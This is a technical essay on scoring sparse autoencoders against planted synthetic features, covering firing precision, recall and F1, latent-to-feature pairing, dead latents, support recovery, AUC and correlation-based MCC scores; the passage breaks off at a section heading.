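# Scoring whether sparse autoencoder latents fire when their planted features are active

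## Planted features and the two halves of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one word of text, and a single number in the list seldom means anything on its own. The autoencoder rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from the thousands it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical role. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters.

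Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. A latent *fires* on an input when its activation is above zero. Much of the practical use of sparse autoencoders depends on when their latents fire. For example, someone who has labelled a latent "French text" will take its firing as a sign that the text is French, and its not firing as a sign that it isn't. If the latent fires on the wrong inputs, it will mislead that person even if its direction is good.

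In a language model, this can't be checked directly because nobody has a list of the model's true features. The field relies on proxies instead, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One proxy, sparse probing, involves training a simple classifier on a handful of latents and measuring how well it recognises a concept. Another, automated interpretation, involves having a language model guess from a written description of a latent which texts will make the latent fire.

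We have reason to distrust such proxies. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting vectors. These scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They describe the constrained autoencoders as matching ordinary ones, but this slightly overstates the result, because ordinary autoencoders were significantly ahead in 21 of 30 sparse-probing comparisons across all the constrained variants. Still, the gaps are small given that training could barely move the constrained directions.

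### Planting the features

The alternative is to build the activations by hand. The experimenter picks $N$ unit vectors $d_1,\dots,d_N$ in a space of $n$ dimensions, draws at random which of them are active on each input and how strongly, and adds them up:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,d_i+b,\qquad c_i=z_i\,m_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active on this input and 0 if it isn't, $m_i$ is a positive strength, and $b$ is an optional constant offset. Most of the $z_i$ are zero on any given input. A direction $d_i$ together with its record of $z_i$ and $c_i$ is a *planted feature*. The autoencoder receives only $x$ during training. The experimenter keeps the rest and can therefore compare any latent with the planted features present in any input.

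These set-ups vary widely in scale. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 planted directions in 50 dimensions. Exactly five are active on every input, each with a strength of at least 0.5. More often, each feature has its own probability $p_i$ of being active, so the number of active features varies from input to input. The average number of active features is the data's *L0*, and the average number of latents that fire is also called L0.

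All of these deliberately have more features than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks trained on sparse inputs can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. One of their networks has two dimensions for five features. When the features are often active, the network stores only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature is rarely active, it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon.

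Only $n$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $n$ dimensions, so directions in superposition have to overlap. The overlaps can be slight, since the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $n$. Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.1 in absolute value. The overlap is larger in a two-dimensional example with three planted directions, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$. An input on which only feature 3 is active, at strength 1, is the vector $(0.6,0.8)$. Its dot product with $d_2$ is 0.8, although feature 2 is inactive. This contribution from other active features is called interference. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measures the degree of superposition by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature. The result is 0 for orthogonal directions and about 0.73 for the three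 in the example.

Synthetic data of this sort suits the autoencoder because its features are directions that add together, as the method assumes. That assumption may not hold for every concept in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the synthetic test as a lower bound, since an architecture that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because real activations may have structure that the synthetic data lacks.

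### Encoder and decoder

A standard sparse autoencoder with $L$ latents consists of two equations:

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. For latent $j$ it takes the dot product of the input with a row of weights $w_j$, adds a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinearity $\sigma$ that sets most values to zero. What comes out, $f_j(x)$, is the latent's activation. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction $v_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. (Some papers leave out the subtraction of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder. The encoder bias can absorb the difference.)

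Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(f)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $S$ penalises activity that isn't sparse and the auxiliary term, which some variants omit, helps revive latents that have stopped firing. No planted direction appears in this loss, and no $z_i$. If the autoencoder finds the planted features, it does so because they happen to be a good way of reconstructing $x$ with few latents.

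The variants in the literature differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The original design uses a ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. The penalty falls on the size of activations as well as on their number.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_j$. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts the latents that fire.
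- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $k\times B$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that some inputs get more latents than others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
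- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss. The first few latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary, which pushes general features towards the front.
- Matching Pursuit autoencoders, from Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, have no separate encoder weights. They pick the decoder direction that best fits the input, subtract its contribution, pick the best fit to the remainder, and repeat for a set number of steps.

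Apart from Matching Pursuit, all of these are one-pass encoders: one linear map, one nonlinearity, and the set of firing latents is final.

Replacing ReLU with JumpReLU affects when latents fire. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a ReLU latent uses the same threshold to determine whether it fires and as the zero point from which its activation is measured. Suppose the encoder's dot product is high when a feature is present and low, though sometimes above zero, when it is absent. With the threshold at zero, the latent fires on many inputs that lack the feature. Raising the threshold prevents those firings but makes the activation too small when the feature is present, and rescaling only partly corrects this. A JumpReLU latent can set the low values to zero without changing the high ones.

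### Direction and firing

Planted data lets an experimenter test separately whether a latent's decoder direction points along a planted direction and whether the encoder makes that latent fire on the inputs where the planted feature is active. In a standard autoencoder, the encoder weights $w_j$ and the decoder direction $v_j$ are different parameters linked only by the reconstruction loss, so one can be right while the other is wrong. In the extreme case, if an autoencoder's dictionary exactly matches the planted one but every encoder bias is lowered until nothing fires, its directions are still perfect but it never detects a feature.

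Chanin ran the opposite check on a public JumpReLU autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2b. He shuffled the decoder so that each latent kept its encoder weights but received another latent's decoder direction, which left the autoencoder unable to reconstruct anything sensible. Its sparse-probing score only went from 0.858 to 0.857, and its automated-interpretation score stayed at 0.790, because both depend on the encoder alone. Its score on a benchmark that edits the model's activations through the decoder fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

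The usual measure of direction is the *decoder cosine*, the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and the planted direction paired with it, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearest matching pairs each planted feature with the latent that has the highest cosine, so two features may share a latent. It can also run the other way, pairing each latent with its nearest feature. One-to-one matching doesn't allow sharing. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the set of pairs with the largest total absolute cosine. The mean absolute cosine over those pairs is the *decoder MCC*, short for mean correlation coefficient. A latent midway between two planted directions counts twice under nearest matching but only once under one-to-one matching. The pairing also matters for firing, since it determines which feature's record the experimenter compares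 with a latent's firings.

### Counting recovered directions

The synthetic experiments in the study by Korznikov and colleagues illustrate how much can be learned from feature directions alone. The team drew 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions to serve as features. Earlier synthetic tests had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, and the team wanted a ratio closer to the 32 or more latents per dimension used on language models. Active features had log-normal strengths, mostly between about 0.6 and 1.6. In one version of the data, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about three in a million to about six in a hundred, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. Both versions had about 20 active features per input on average. The team trained four architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and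 Matryoshka), each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the number of features and the average number active per input.

They scored reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that $\hat{x}$ captures, and recovery by the cosine between each planted direction and its nearest decoder direction.

| | Equal probabilities | Long-tailed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
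| TopK | 99.9% of features recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |

With equal probabilities, the three weaker architectures explained about 67% of the variance, which looks like reasonable reconstruction, but for BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. With long-tailed probabilities, all four architectures explained about 71%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its hard limit on every input allows fewer other solutions, though they did not test this. They also found that TopK autoencoders with frozen random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones on language-model activations, and they conclude that TopK's success on the planted data is probably partly due to the simple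 set-up.

The study is convincing on its main point, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary. It did not score whether latents fire when their planted features are active, although it could have, because the generator drew an on-or-off value for every feature on every input. The only scores, including those for a supplementary run on the SynthSAEBench data, are explained variance and cosine similarity to the nearest latent. Explained variance depends on which latents fire, but it measures only their combined effect, and here it reached 67% even though the dictionary contained hardly any of the planted directions.

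The recovery figures therefore don't show how well the encoder performs. A latent whose cosine falls somewhat short of 0.8 might still fire on roughly the right inputs. The TopK autoencoder's dictionary is practically the planted one, but its firing can't be entirely right. With $k=20$, it fires 20 latents on every input, while the number of active features in the equal-probability data varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. On an input with 25 active features it must miss at least five, and on an input with 15 at least five of its firings must be false. The number of firings matches the number of active features on only about one input in eleven. Interference among some 20 overlapping directions summed into 100 dimensions could easily add errors beyond these mismatches in count, and none of them would lower the cosine-based score of 99.9%.

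## Firing precision, firing recall and recovery of the active set

An experimenter who knows which planted features are active on each input can treat a latent as a detector and mark it right or wrong every time. The experimenter pairs the latent with a feature, decides how large an activation counts as firing, counts agreements and disagreements over a sample of inputs, turns the counts into scores, and averages the scores over many latents. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature closest to its decoder direction, count any activation above zero as firing, and average over all latents. Other choices are defensible at nearly every step, and some of them change the score substantially for the same autoencoder.

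### Hits, false alarms and misses

Suppose the sample has 100,000 inputs and a planted feature is active on 1,000 of them. Its latent fires on 1,500 inputs, and on 900 of these the feature is active. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 900 hits | 600 false alarms |
| Latent silent | 100 misses | 98,400 correct silences |

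Firing precision is the share of the latent's firings that are hits, here 900/1,500 = 0.60. Firing recall is the share of the feature's active occasions on which the latent fires, 900/1,000 = 0.90. The benchmark belongs to SAELens, an open-source library for training sparse autoencoders, and Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the same definitions in the usual notation. With $TP$ for hits, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses,

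$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The latent's firing F1 is 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a latent can't score well by firing all the time. On this sample, a latent that always fired would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the latent is right, is 99.3%, but a latent that never fires would score 99.0%. The feature is almost always absent, so nearly all the correct results are the 98,400 inputs on which the latent is correctly silent. Precision, recall and F1 exclude these true negatives.

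Precision and recall have the same numerator, so the ratio of recall to precision equals the ratio of how often the latent fires to how often its feature is active. Here the latent fires 1.5 times as often as its feature is active, so its recall is 1.5 times its precision. A latent that fires as often as its feature is active has equal precision and recall, whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.1.

The rarity of a feature matters more than one might expect. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the feature is active, and let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of *inactive* inputs on which the latent fires. Then

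$$P=\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)\,a}.$$

Suppose a feature is active on 0.05% of inputs, and a latent always fires when the feature is active but also fires on 0.1% of inactive inputs. In 100,000 inputs, the latent has 50 hits and about 100 false alarms, so its precision is only about one third. For a precision of 0.9, it would need to have no more than one false alarm in about 18,000 inactive inputs. If the feature were active on 40% of inputs, the original false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give a precision above 0.998.

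These two frequencies are the ends of the range in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. A low F1 on a rare feature is therefore hard to compare with a low F1 on a common one, since the first latent may separate active from inactive inputs far better than the second. The baseline F1 also varies with the feature's frequency $p$. A latent that fires on every input has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.57 for a feature active 40% of the time and 0.001 for one active 0.05% of the time.

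Rare features also need a large sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example configuration in the benchmark's documentation evaluates on 500,000 inputs. The rarest features are active on about 250 of them, so a measured recall of 0.90 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. That error hardly affects an average over thousands of latents, but it matters when ranking individual latents.

### Which feature a latent answers for

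Pairing latents with planted features by decoder cosine uses only the weights, not the firing data. A latent then scores well only if it fires for the same feature that its decoder direction adds to the reconstruction. If the decoder direction points at feature A but the encoder responds to feature B, the latent is paired with A and scores badly.

The experimenter could instead pair by activity, choosing for each latent the feature whose record best agrees with the latent's firings. This rule would pair the same latent with B and might give it a perfect score. This inflates the score because the experimenter searches thousands of features for the best agreement and then reports that agreement. If the search maximises F1, the latent's F1 can't be lower than under cosine pairing on the same sample. Choosing partners on one sample and scoring on another would remove the part of the gain that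 is due to chance, but the latent would still be paired with B. Pairing by activity suits someone who only reads latents, for instance to flag French text, but it is the wrong test for someone who also edits the model with the decoder direction.

The published accounts of SynthSAEBench differ on which rule it uses. In the benchmark paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define the partner of latent $j$ as

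$$i^*(j)=\arg\max_i\,|v_j^\top d_i| ,$$

the feature with the largest absolute decoder cosine, and they score firing against that partner. In the documentation they write only of the "best-matching" feature. Chanin, in his later audit of benchmarks, describes the same F1 score as pairing each latent with its "best-correlated" feature, which sounds like pairing by activity. Cosine pairing is the likelier reading. The paper has the only explicit formula, nothing in the documentation conflicts with it, and people in this field often use "correlation" loosely for cosine, as in the name of the decoder MCC.

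One of Chanin's control autoencoders would show whether latents were paired with features by activity or by cosine similarity. He shuffled the decoder of a JumpReLU autoencoder trained on the benchmark, in the same way as for the Gemma-2-2b autoencoder. Pairing by activity would leave its F1 unchanged, since the shuffle doesn't alter the encoder. Cosine pairing would match nearly every latent with a feature its encoder doesn't respond to, and the F1 would fall close to zero. Another control, a hand-built oracle with the exact planted directions and activations, can't be used to distinguish the rules because it scores 1.0 under both.

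Cosine pairing always gives a latent a partner, even when the match is poor. The benchmark's planted directions have an average cosine of about 0.15 with their nearest neighbours, and a random direction would have about the same cosine with its closest planted feature. If a latent's best cosine is 0.15, the pairing is down to chance, and a low F1 reveals little about the latent's encoder. The benchmark sets no minimum cosine, so it helps to read each F1 alongside the cosine of its pair. F1 can also be high when the decoder is less well aligned with the planted features. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a firing F1 of 0.97 on the benchmark with a decoder MCC of only 0.84.

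The absolute value in the formula causes a different problem. Activations are never negative, so a latent whose decoder cosine is −0.9 subtracts the planted direction whenever it fires, yet its F1 will be close to 1 if it fires on the right inputs. Training is unlikely to produce such a latent, because the subtraction adds to the reconstruction error unless other latents have overshot. Mismatches are more common among weakly aligned latents. For example, a latent with a cosine of 0.30 to feature A and −0.35 to feature B is matched to B, although it helps to reconstruct only A. Keeping the sign of the cosine would avoid both problems.

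When two latents share a feature, their scores depend on the matching method. Suppose each latent fires on a different half of the occasions when the feature is active, and never otherwise. Under nearest matching, both are matched to that feature, and each gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Under one-to-one matching, only one latent keeps the feature. The other is matched to a leftover feature and gets an F1 near zero, which roughly halves the pair's average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use one-to-one matching for the decoder MCC but nearest matching for firing. They report sharing separately as *uniqueness*, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents. For Matching Pursuit autoencoders with an L0 of 25, uniqueness was 0.83, so 4,096 latents were matched to about 3,400 different features.

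### Averaging, and latents that never fire

Averaging F1 over latents leaves out features that have no latent. Chanin's oracle has 4,096 latents and the benchmark has 16,384 planted features, so three quarters of the features have no latent. The oracle's mean F1 is still 1.0, because each of its latents fires exactly when its feature is active. Averaging over features, with a zero for each one that lacks a latent, would give 0.25.

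Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents because a score that counted every missing feature would mostly measure the autoencoder's width. They recommend autoencoders narrower than the planted dictionary, since they expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. Their average measures how far one can trust a latent picked at random, but not how many of the planted features the autoencoder recovers. In the long-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues, three of four architectures recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, yet an average over latents could still be fairly high if many latents tracked the same frequent features and fired for them correctly.

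A third option is to add up the hits, false alarms and misses of all latents and compute one precision and one recall from the totals. With this pooling, common features can outweigh rare ones. Suppose feature A is active on 40,000 of 100,000 inputs, and its latent has 39,600 hits, 400 false alarms and 400 misses. Feature B is active on 50 inputs, and its latent fires only on 50 other inputs. The pooled F1 is 0.989. The mean of the two latents' F1 scores is 0.495, which is a fairer description of a dictionary in which one of the two latents fails completely.

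The mean F1 over latents can't be calculated from the mean precision and mean recall alone. If one latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse, both means are 0.55, and so is their harmonic mean, but each latent's F1 is about 0.18. The benchmark averages each score separately, so its F1 curve probably won't exactly match the harmonic mean of its precision and recall curves.

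A dead latent, one that never fires on the evaluation sample, has no true positives and no false positives, so its precision is 0/0. Its recall is zero as long as its matched planted feature is active at least once. F1 is then undefined when computed from precision and recall, but the formula based on counts gives $0/(0+0+FN)=0$. An evaluation therefore has to either drop dead latents or score them as zero.

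The treatment of dead latents can change the average considerably. If 400 of 4,096 latents are dead and the rest have a mean F1 of 0.80, scoring the dead ones as zero lowers the mean to 0.72, while dropping them leaves it at 0.80. Dropping them also means that an autoencoder's mean F1 can rise when its worst latents die. Zero seems the better convention for F1 and recall. Neither option is very satisfactory for precision, because a latent that never fires has never given a false alarm, so it is better to report the number of dead latents beside the average.

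SAELens reports the number of dead latents separately, but its documentation doesn't specify how they enter the averages. In the paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the scores as means "across all latents", which suggests that dead latents count as zeros. They also attribute the weaker scores of Matryoshka autoencoders at low L0 to dead latents, which could not lower an average if they were left out of it. This isn't conclusive, because they found on closer inspection that these latents still fire occasionally, though far less often than once in the window used to define a dead latent. A latent that fires a handful of times has a defined precision and a recall close to zero, so it could lower average recall even if dead latents were excluded. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the sample size. One that fires on average once in 300,000 inputs has about a one in five chance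 of never firing in an evaluation of 500,000.

### Scoring one input at a time

Everything so far follows a single latent through many inputs. The same record can be laid out as a grid with one row per input and one column per pair of feature and latent. Reading along a row, the experimenter compares the set of features that are active on that input, $S$, with the set of features whose latents fire, $\hat S$. Researchers call $S$ the *support*, and four scores for it are in common use:

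$$\text{support precision}=\frac{|S\cap\hat S|}{|\hat S|},\qquad \text{support recall}=\frac{|S\cap\hat S|}{|S|},\qquad \text{Jaccard overlap}=\frac{|S\cap\hat S|}{|S\cup\hat S|},$$

and exact recovery, which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are active and latents 1, 2, 4 and 5 fire, where each latent has the same number as its matched feature. Two of the four firing latents match active features, so support precision is 0.50. Two of the three active features have a matched latent that fires, so support recall is 0.67. The two sets share two of five distinct members, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.40. Exact recovery is 0 because the sets differ, and it would still be 0 if only one latent were wrong.

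*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses support precision and recall, after matching latents to features one-to-one by decoder direction. One-to-one matching is nearly essential because if two latents shared a feature and both fired, the experimenter would have to decide whether $\hat S$ contains one correct member or two.

The two ratios again share a numerator, so

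$$\text{support precision}\times|\hat S|=\text{support recall}\times|S| .$$

Firing precision and firing recall are equal when an encoder fires exactly as many latents as there are active features. If ten features are active, ten latents fire and six of the firings are right, both scores are 0.6, because the four false firings are matched by four missed ones. If every input has exactly $k$ active features and the $k$ values chosen by a TopK encoder are all positive, the two scores are always equal, so reporting both adds no information.

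When the number of active features varies between inputs, a fixed $k$ limits either precision or recall, however good the encoder is. The TopK autoencoder of Korznikov and colleagues fires 20 latents per input, so its support recall can be at most 0.80 when 25 features are active, and its support precision can be at most 0.75 when 15 are.

An encoder can get high support recall just by firing most of its latents. One that fires a random 90% of them will find 90% of the active features on average, but its expected precision is only the share of features that are active, which is 0.1 when ten out of 100 are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders that performed much like this random encoder, firing around 90% of their latents at a precision of about 0.1.

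Row scores and column scores can differ sharply for the same autoencoder, because frequent features appear in many more rows. Suppose an autoencoder has 4,096 latents that always fire when their features are active and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each, with about 25 of their features active on a typical input. About four latents then fire falsely per input, so support precision is around 25/29, or 0.86. But a latent whose feature is active on 0.05% of inputs has a firing precision of one third. The list of firing latents is therefore a mostly reliable guide to which features are present in a given text, even though two thirds of the texts on which that particular latent fires don't contain its feature.

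Exact recovery is much stricter than the other scores. In the same example, every active feature has a firing latent, but the chance that none of the roughly 4,070 other latents gives a false alarm is under 2% if their errors are independent. Misses also make exact recovery less likely. An encoder that detects each active feature with probability 0.95, independently, detects all of them 86% of the time when there are three, but only 17% of the time when there are 34, the average number in SynthSAEBench. On data this dense, exact recovery will usually be near zero and won't distinguish a good encoder from a mediocre one. It is more useful in small experiments and in theory, where results typically give conditions under which an algorithm recovers the whole support.

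Support recall depends on whether $S$ includes active features that have no latent. On the benchmark, about 34 features are active per input, but only about 25 of them are among the 4,096 most frequent, the ones Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect an autoencoder of the recommended width to learn. The oracle therefore has a support recall of about 0.74 if $S$ contains every active feature, and 1.0 if it contains only those with a latent. The first version measures how much of the input the autoencoder has accounted for, while the second tests the encoder alone. A published support recall is hard to interpret unless the width of the dictionary is known.

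### Cut-offs and AUC

All of these scores count a latent as firing when its activation is above zero. This rule is strict for a plain ReLU latent, because an activation of 0.001 caused by interference counts as a full false alarm. A JumpReLU latent has a positive activation only if it passes a learned threshold, and a TopK latent only if it ranks among the k largest. The rule therefore affects each architecture differently, and part of a difference in firing precision between ReLU and JumpReLU may come from faint activations that a user would ignore.

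Raising the cut-off can change a latent's scores considerably without retraining. In the worked example, suppose that 500 of the latent's 600 false alarms, but only 50 of its 900 hits, have activations below 0.2. With the cut-off at 0.2, the latent fires 950 times, and 850 of these are hits. Its precision rises from 0.60 to 0.89, its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and its F1 rises from 0.72 to 0.87.

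An experimenter could tune the cut-off for each latent separately, as long as the tuning and scoring use different inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for the supervised classifiers, called probes, that they trained on the benchmark for comparison. For each feature, they tried 499 cut-offs on 200,000 inputs and kept the one with the highest F1, but they left the cut-off for the latents at zero. Some of the probes' lead over the latents may therefore be due to tuning. It is hard to guess how much, because tuning can help a latent only by raising its cut-off, which removes false alarms. Lowering the cut-off can't recover a miss, because the nonlinearity has already set the activation to zero, the same value as on every other input where the latent doesn't fire.

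The planted feature needs a cut-off as well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw the strength of an active feature uniformly between 0 and 1, so its strength is below 0.1 on a tenth of the occasions when it is active. A latent that misses these occasions loses a tenth of its recall, but they contribute only a thousandth of the feature's total squared strength, so missing them adds very little to the training loss.

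SynthSAEBench counts a feature as active when $z_i=1$, but such a feature can still have zero strength, because the generator draws the strength from a normal distribution and replaces negative draws with zero. This almost never matters in the standard configuration, where the means are 4 to 5 and the standard deviations are mostly small. In one additional experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation to as much as 10, where nearly a third of the draws would be negative. F1 fell for every architecture at high standard deviations, which they attribute to weak activations that are hard to tell from interference. If the evaluation used $z_i$ literally, part of the fall would be an artefact, since no encoder can detect a feature that contributes nothing to the input. The same problem arises in hierarchical data, where the generator sets a child feature's strength to zero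 whenever its parent is absent. Counting a feature as active only when its final strength $c_i$ is above zero avoids both problems.

An experimenter can avoid choosing a single cut-off for the latent by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The result is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the *AUC*. The AUC equals the probability that the latent has a higher activation on a randomly chosen input where the feature is active than on a randomly chosen input where it is inactive, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, and a latent that carries no information about the feature would get 0.5.

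AUC shows whether a latent carries the information, separately from whether its threshold is well placed. But it doesn't show how the latent behaves at the cut-off it actually uses, and it doesn't reflect how rare the feature is. Take the earlier example of a latent with 900 hits and 600 false alarms. If every hit is stronger than every false alarm, a higher cut-off would remove all the false alarms and raise F1 from 0.72 to 0.95. If every false alarm is stronger than every hit, no cut-off can improve on 0.72. The AUC is 0.950 in the first case and 0.944 in the second.

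The two are so close because AUC measures the 600 false alarms against the 99,000 inactive inputs, while precision measures them against the hits. The latent for the rare feature has perfect recall and a precision of one third, yet its AUC is at least 0.999. The benchmark's probes also have AUC and accuracy close to 1, with means of 0.9999 and 0.9998, while their mean F1 is 0.974. A precision-recall curve is much more informative for rare features, since precision falls as soon as false alarms become numerous relative to hits.

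Barin-Pacela and colleagues use AUC to measure how well a latent detects whether the first planted feature has a strength above 0.5, so an input on which the feature is active but weak counts as negative. Of all the latents, they select the one with the highest AUC on data that resembles the training set, then report its AUC both there and on inputs with new combinations of features. This selection pairs the latent with the feature by activity, although testing on the new combinations gives some protection against lucky choices.

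They also point out that this comparison favours their supervised baseline, a linear map trained to output each planted feature's strength in its own dimension. One of its dimensions is trained to match the first feature, whereas an autoencoder has no reason to devote a single latent to it. For comparisons in the main text, they therefore train the same classifier on all of each method's outputs and report its accuracy. In the data with new combinations, their AUC also can't show whether a latent stays silent when the first feature is absent, because that feature is active on every input. It only measures whether the latent responds more to strong occurrences than to weak ones.

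## Correlation between a latent's activation and the feature's true magnitude

Precision, recall and F1 treat activations of 0.1 and 10 alike, because both are above zero. The size of the activation matters to anyone who ranks texts by how strongly a latent fires or feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model. With planted data, the experimenter can check whether the latent's activation rises and falls with the feature's true strength $c_i$.

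The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For latent $j$ and feature $i$ it is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(f_j,\,c_i)}{\operatorname{sd}(f_j)\,\operatorname{sd}(c_i)},$$

computed over all inputs, with $c_i=0$ wherever the feature is absent. It equals 1 whenever the activation is a rising straight-line function of the true strength, whatever the slope of the line and wherever it crosses zero. The mean of its absolute value over a set $M$ of one-to-one matched pairs is the *code MCC*:

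$$\text{code MCC}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|r_{ij}|.$$

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) defines the score this way and pairs latents with features using the Hungarian algorithm, apparently run on the correlations. This matches them by activity and ignores the decoder direction.

### Three scores called MCC

O'Neill and colleagues call this score MCC, for mean correlation coefficient. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the same name and credit the score to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016). In SynthSAEBench, however, MCC means the decoder MCC, which doesn't use activations. Chanin later calls the decoder score GT-MCC, for "ground truth", which only slightly reduces the ambiguity.

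O'Neill and colleagues also use the name MCC for a measure of dictionary quality, the correlation between the coordinates of a learned direction and those of a true one. This equals the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average coordinate. The subtraction makes little difference in hundreds of dimensions, but it can matter in their main experiments, which have only eight.

In ordinary classification, MCC stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses only the four counts of hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences:

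$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The latent with 900 hits, 600 false alarms and 100 misses in 100,000 inputs has a Matthews coefficient of 0.73, close to its F1 of 0.72. If a feature had the same strength whenever it was active, and its latent had the same activation whenever it fired, $r_{ij}$ would equal the Matthews coefficient.

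Confusing these scores can reverse a conclusion. In the experiment where a wider spread of feature strengths lowered F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that MCC rose for every architecture. Someone who mistook this MCC for a code correlation would conclude that the latents had become better at tracking strength. The rise instead reflects better decoder directions, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to high variance making them more salient.

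### Errors that correlation misses

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1, and its latent outputs 1 when the feature is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The activation is $0.05+0.95\,c$, where $c$ is the feature's true magnitude. This is linear in $c$, so the correlation is exactly 1. But if any activation above zero counts as firing, the latent fires on every input, so its firing precision is 0.01 and its firing gives no information about whether the feature is present. With a cut-off of 0.1, the latent would fire exactly when the feature is active.

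Correlation gives larger false firings more weight. If a feature is active at strength 1 on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, and a latent matches it on all of those but also fires on 1,000 others, the latent's F1 is 0.67 however strong the false firings are. The correlation is 0.995 if the false firings have an activation of 0.1, and 0.70 if they have an activation of 1. This weighting is sensible for reconstruction, since a faint false firing adds little to the error, but much less sensible for deciding whether a text is in French.

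A latent whose activation is always half the feature's true magnitude has a correlation of 1 and an F1 of 1. The code MCC also ignores scale by design. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that a score of 1 means the codes are right up to reordering and rescaling. This is reasonable because an autoencoder can halve an activation and double the length of the decoder vector without changing the reconstruction. If the decoder vectors have unit length, as the planted ones do, this rescaling is impossible and the half-strength activation is wrong. Otherwise, the experimenter should multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before comparing magnitudes.

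### Why the shared zeros matter

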